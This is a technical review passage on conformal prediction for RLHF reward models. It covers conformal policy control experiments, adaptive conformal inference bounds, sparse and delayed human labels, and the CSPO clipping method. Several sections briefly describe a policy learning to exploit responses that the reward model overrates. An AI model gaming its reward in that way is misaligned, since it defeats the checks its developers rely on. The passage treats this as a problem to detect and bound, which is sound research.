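The first experiment tests the search rule without changing a policy. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions, which GPT-4o had split into separate claims. The method removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This share can go up or down as the threshold rises. The researchers tried 20 targets for the loss, from 0.5% to 10%, using 70% of the questions for calibration, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The average loss stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, one that replaces each loss with a monotone upper bound and one based on multiple hypothesis tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the labels may share errors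 with the model's own answers.

In the second experiment, a policy chose which records to label for a regression model. The datasets covered robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending, and had 1,503 to 33,005 records each. The policy favored records about which the model was uncertain, and the researchers made unusual records more likely to violate an artificial constraint. They started with 48 labeled records, about 10 of them for calibration, and added 10 more one at a time. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without the constraint.

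The third experiment is the closest to RLHF. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and a test function that imitates protein design scored them and marked some as infeasible. Prinster and colleagues trained the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then ran 20 rounds of DPO. More than 80% of the sequences became infeasible without control, whereas with it the infeasible share tracked the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

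These results support the basic mechanism, but a 60% failure rate is far higher than a developer would accept in a chatbot. A program supplied every loss in the third experiment, and none of the three experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. With long responses, the density ratios would be noisier and rejection sampling might need many more draws.

#### The quantity under control

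Conformal Policy Control limits the deployed policy's loss, averaged over prompts, responses and calibration sets. It doesn't give an interval for each reward. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds only on average, so losses on particular kinds of prompt can be much higher.

A team can still use the method to protect existing intervals by defining the loss as 1 when a rater's grade falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. If the intervals have 90% coverage under the reference policy and the team tolerates 15% misses, the method searches for the largest cap at which coverage stays near 85%. This cap could be tight, since the KL-penalized policy in the Gaussian example reaches a 15% miss rate after only about 0.3 nats.

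Computing the loss requires labels, which for most chatbot responses means human judgments of the safe policy's output. The distribution of prompts and the way people judge responses must also stay the same. Prinster and colleagues note that a change in the prompts may require recalibration. New raters or guidelines would also require it.

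## Adaptive conformal prediction with continuing human labels

Reweighting and limits on the policy both assume that raters judge each text as they did during calibration. A team that keeps collecting labels can drop this assumption by adjusting its intervals as the labels come in. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the standard method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which makes no assumption about how prompts, responses or raters change.

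### The update rule and its bound

ACI replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working miss rate αₜ, which it uses to compute the interval in round t. Once the label for that round arrives, it sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. If the working miss rate falls below 0, the method returns every possible label. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty set.

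The bound on the long-run average follows in three steps.

1. The working miss rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the set contains every label, so the round can't be a miss and the next update goes up. Above 1, the set is empty, so the round must be a miss and the next update goes down. A single update is smaller than γ, so it can't go further than γ past either limit.
2. Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (α × T − number of misses).
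3. The average miss rate therefore differs from α by |α₁ − α_{T+1}|/(γT), which is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a starting value of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, this is 91/T. The average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labeled rounds, and within 0.91 points after 10,000. Most of this range is harmless because it lies below the target. The number of misses can exceed its target by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, or 11, however long the run lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, the miss rate is therefore between 0.9% and 11.1%.

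The proof only counts hits and misses and doesn't use probabilities, so it holds even if a policy trains against the intervals, earlier labels influence later responses, or a new pool of raters takes over. UARM's fixed calibration set doesn't protect against these changes.

| Step γ | Average miss rate after 1,000 labels | Average miss rate after 10,000 labels | Most misses above the target number |
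|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | within 18.1 points | within 1.81 points | 21 |
| 0.01 | within 9.1 points | within 0.91 points | 11 |
| 0.1 | within 1.0 point | within 0.10 points | 2 |
| 10 | within 0.11 points | within 0.01 points | 1 |

The last row has the tightest bound and the worst intervals. If the working miss rate starts at 0.1 and the first interval contains the label, the rate rises to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses. That miss lowers the rate to −7.9, and the method returns every label for eight rounds until the rate is back at 0.1. If the first interval misses instead, nine rounds of full sets follow. Either way, each block of ten rounds contains exactly one miss, whatever the reward model predicts. For pairwise judgments, the method would mostly return both verdicts and occasionally neither. Good average coverage therefore doesn't show that the intervals are informative.

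Step sizes used in practice are much smaller. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Over periods of 500 trading days, ACI's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day were an independent draw with a 90% chance of coverage. The method with a fixed miss rate clearly failed to stay that close for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

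### Tuning the step and controlling shorter periods

ACI adapts slowly if the step is small, and its intervals jump between wide and narrow if the step is large. Gibbs and Candès derive a bound that favors a step proportional to the square root of how much the ideal working miss rate changes per round, but nobody knows that change in advance. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several copies of ACI with different steps and gives more weight to those with a lower recent quantile loss. Its guarantees apply to shorter periods, but they bound the quantile loss instead of the miss rate.

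Quantile tracking, a close relative of ACI, adjusts the threshold for the nonconformity score directly. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound for it that holds over every window of W rounds. If nonconformity scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate in the window exceeds α by at most

(B + γ)/(γW).

With B = 1 and γ = 0.01, that is 10.1 points for a window of 1,000 rounds. For windows shorter than about 112 rounds, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

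### Labels for only some responses

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs a label after every prediction, and human raters can't provide that many during RLHF. In *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on math problems for 500 steps with 4,096 responses per step, or about 2 million responses in total. Human raters could grade only a tiny fraction of them.

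If a team skips the updates for unrated responses, the bound holds only for the rated ones. Users who mostly rate answers that annoy them would then provide little information about the rest. Random sampling avoids this problem. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues leave the working miss rate unchanged when no label arrives. When one does, they divide the step by the probability p that the response would be labeled:

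αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + (γ/p) × (α − missₜ).

On average over the random sampling, the working miss rate moves as much as it would with full labeling. The resulting bound covers all rounds, including unlabeled ones, but it applies to the expected miss rate. Zhao and colleagues state it for every individual run, although their proof averages over the sampling. It can't hold for every run, because there is always some chance that a run gets no labels. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) correctly states this kind of guarantee as a bound on expected misses, which weakens as the smallest labeling probability falls.

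Sampling doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for a given bound. Suppose raters grade 1% of responses. With γ = 0.01, each label has an effective step of 1, so a single miss lowers the working miss rate from 0.1 to −0.8. The method then returns every possible label until about eight more ratings arrive, which takes about 800 responses. Keeping the effective step at 0.01 requires γ = 0.0001. After 100,000 responses, about 1,000 of them labeled, the bound is again 9.1 points. Sampling also makes the miss rate vary between runs. If the rate is near 10%, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1 point with 1,000 labels, the same as in a simple survey of that size.

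This guarantee holds even if the policy depends on earlier labels, as long as the team knows each labeling probability and samples without regard to whether the interval missed. Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on stock prices with 10% of the labels visible. Small and medium steps kept coverage near 90% with fairly narrow intervals, while the largest step produced much wider ones.

#### Labels that replace predictions

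Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a stricter setting in which the system either returns a prediction set or requests the label, so it gets no feedback on whether a returned set was correct. Their method requests labels in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of the T rounds, which is 1% for a million rounds, and uses them to estimate how each threshold in a fixed list would have performed.

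A threshold's reward is at least β when its set contains the label and zero otherwise. The full set's reward is always exactly β, so if a method does almost as well as the best fixed threshold, its coverage can't be far below β but may be above it. With 100 candidate thresholds and a million rounds, the paper's formula guarantees expected coverage of at least β minus 5.3 percentage points, counting each request for a label as a miss.

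Their proof assumes that the whole data stream is fixed in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a monitor that reads incoming prompts but doesn't affect them. It fails if a policy trains on the intervals, because the responses then depend on the method's earlier random choices.

### Labels that arrive late

Human ratings may arrive hours or days after a response, when the policy has already produced many more. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyze a fixed delay of τ rounds. Their version of ACI amounts to τ separate sequences that take turns, each with its own working miss rate. With a delay of 100 rounds, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, each sequence gets only 100 labels, and the bound on the gap between the average and target miss rates is 91 percentage points.

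A single shared threshold gives a much better bound. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, update it whenever a label arrives. With nonconformity scores between 0 and 1, the average miss rate is then within

1/(γT) + (longest delay + 1)/T

of the target. An immediate label counts as a delay of 0 here, so the same example has a longest delay of 99 and a bound of 2 points.

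Delays also cause the method to overcorrect, because many misses can arrive before the wider intervals take effect. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) reduces this by averaging the updates for labels that arrive together. A team could do the same in RLHF by having raters grade 20 random responses from each training step and making one update with their average miss rate. If all responses in a step share one working miss rate and the grades arrive before the next step, the expected miss rate over 500 steps (10,000 grades) is at most 12.2% with γ = 0.01. By Wang and Simeone's formula, each further step of delay would add about 0.2 percentage points.

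Raters can also handle only so many responses at a time. Wang and Simeone give slow human annotation as an example, and propose a method for the case where only K predictions can wait for labels at once. It decides at random which predictions to follow up and for how long, then corrects for the missing labels with inverse probabilities. Apart from constant factors, the expected gap from the target shrinks like

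(longest delay/T)^(K/(K+1)).

For a million responses and a delay of up to 1,000 rounds, this is 3.2 points with one slot, 0.24 points with seven, and 0.1 points with unlimited slots, so a few slots give most of the benefit. The guarantee covers every response, including those whose labels never arrive.

These bounds concern the whole run. A late label's usefulness for the next interval depends on how much has changed during the delay. The main term in El Halabi and Brandt's bound on coverage at a single time is the change in the ideal working miss rate over the delay. If a policy learns a new way to get high scores within 20 training steps and ratings take 40 steps to arrive, each correction is based on an outdated policy.

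### Past averages and the current policy

Developers usually care most about the policy at the end of training, but ACI bounds the average miss rate over all rounds so far. With 10,000 labeled rounds and a step of 0.01, that average can't exceed 10.11%. The window bound for quantile tracking still allows a miss rate of 20.1% over the last 1,000 rounds, when the policy is closest to the one users will receive. The guarantee ends when labeling stops, because the method can no longer use new misses to correct the intervals.

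Suppose the policy discovers a type of response that the reward model overrates by more than any residual in the calibration set. ACI misses 12 times in a row before the working miss rate falls below 0. It then returns the full set of grades until the rate recovers, when it returns a finite interval that misses again. In the long run, it returns nine full sets for each miss. The average miss rate is the promised 10%, but none of the intervals is useful.

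Recomputing the residuals from recent labels helps here because the calibration set then includes the new type of response. Gibbs and Candès did this in the stock experiment, using the last 1,250 trading days. A reward model would need enough recent grades to estimate a quantile, and the regression from scores to grades may need refitting too.

#### Misses on the highest-scoring responses

Even if the average miss rate is correct at every training step, misses can be concentrated where they do the most harm. Suppose the policy generates eight responses to each prompt. If the highest-scoring response has an 80% miss rate and the other seven have a miss rate of zero, the average is 10%. Training reinforces the highest-scoring response most strongly, so the policy learns mainly from the least reliable scores.

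A team can run a separate copy of ACI on these winners, since the bound holds for any sequence. Over 1,000 rated winners, the intervals would then miss at most 11.1% of the time. This requires a second supply of labels, and the policy could still exploit one kind of error among the winners while the intervals hold for the rest.

#### Policies that use the intervals

A policy given uncertainty estimates may not learn to act cautiously. Huang and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where a model predicted the distance to the nearest car. A simple rule switched to a cautious driving policy when the prediction and its conformal threshold indicated danger. They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy that took the threshold as an input.

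In a test with the speed limit raised from 30 to 40 meters per second, above the range used in training, the trained policy drove for an average of 25.0 seconds out of a possible 40 before colliding. The switching rule lasted 37.8 seconds but drove more slowly. The predictor received a label for every forecast within moments, but even these labels did not teach the policy to use the threshold well.

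### Conformal sequence-level policy optimization

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues applied a rolling conformal method to the reinforcement learning of reasoning models. Their method, CSPO, addresses changes in the policy during training rather than errors in the reward model. Training often reuses one batch of responses for several updates, and each update moves the policy away from the one that generated them. To keep updates moderate, algorithms use clipping, which limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed too much.

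CSPO measures this change with

W = (new probability of the response / old probability)^(1/length),

which is the average ratio per token in the geometric sense. If every token of a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but W is only 1.01. An earlier algorithm, GSPO, clips W at fixed limits. CSPO stores the values of W from recent training steps, two in the main experiments, and sets the limits at their lower and upper quantiles. It then widens the range if necessary to include 1. With a nominal miss rate of 10% split evenly, the limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

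The buffer contains no rewards, human grades or correct answers. A "miss" in CSPO is a response whose W falls outside the limits, so coverage describes how much the policy changes, not whether a reward is right. The old policy in the ratio is the one from the start of the current training step, so the limits don't control the total distance from the reference policy. CSPO also doesn't use ACI's update. It recomputes quantiles without correcting for past misses.

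#### What the theorems assume

Yang and colleagues don't claim that the stored values are exchangeable with new ones. They prove that the probability of falling outside the limits is at most

α + 2ε + 2D.

Here ε is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the stored values and the one they were drawn from, and D is how far that distribution has shifted by the current step. If both are 5 percentage points, the bound is 30% instead of 10%. The number of stored values doesn't determine ε, because training evaluates the same responses repeatedly. The standard conformal guarantee in the appendix requires the pair of policies to be fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover the rolling buffer.

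Further results bound how much clipping changes the training objective and its gradient. The gradient result assumes that the policy's gradients are bounded, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not be true for neural networks. They also state that their theorems don't establish a limit on KL divergence or an improvement in reward. If training becomes unstable and W spreads out, the quantiles move apart, so CSPO allows larger changes when tighter limits might be safer.

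#### Experiments

The experiments used two versions of Qwen3-1.7B. ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, reports whether the model succeeded. For the math problems, a program compared the final answer with the correct one.

| Method | ALFWorld tasks completed | Average accuracy on six math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| GRPO | 52.3% | 30.4% |
| DAPO | 53.1% | 31.4% |
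| GSPO | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| CSPO | 64.1% | 34.1% |

CSPO's gain over GSPO in math is less than one point, and the results table gives no measure of variation between runs. The advantage also depends on α. CSPO's average accuracy was 33.5% at α = 0.2, about the same as GSPO's, and 32.4% at α = 0.4. The ALFWorld difference is much larger, but GSPO did unusually badly there, possibly because its fixed limits suited the task poorly. CSPO looks like a reasonable way to choose clipping limits, but none of the experiments measured the coverage of a human judgment or used a reward model trained on preferences.

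### Checked answers and human preferences as feedback

Automatic checking meets ACI's requirements far better than human rating does. A program can check all 2 million responses in a run like the one on math problems, usually before the next update, and it applies the same standard throughout. But if a program gives the correct reward, training can use it directly, and an interval around a reward model's prediction adds little. Intervals are more useful when checking is slow or expensive, or when a system has to decide how far to trust an answer before checking it.

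Labels for qualities such as tone or helpfulness have to come from people, and the sampling and delay methods described above apply. If the raters change, the bound still holds, but the average measures something different.

As with a fixed calibration set, wrong labels can raise the miss rate for the correct labels by at most the share of labels that are wrong. A test suite that mislabels 2% of programs adds at most 2 percentage points to the bound on the miss rate. Raters who misjudge nearly half of the answers, as some did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, would make the bound useless as a guarantee of correctness.

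A wrong signal about whether the prediction set missed the label can be worse than a wrong label. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) allows this signal to be wrong. The system may then record a miss even when the set contains every possible label, so the working miss rate can keep falling below its usual limit. Computing the signal from a stored label prevents this, because a set of all possible labels always contains whatever label the rater entered.

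When a single ACI sequence combines many checked answers with a few human ratings, it can meet its average target despite poor coverage on the human ratings. If 95% of the labels come from math problems and 5% from people judging style, the sequence could meet a 10% target with a miss rate of 6% on math and 86% on style. Style needs a separate sequence with enough human labels.
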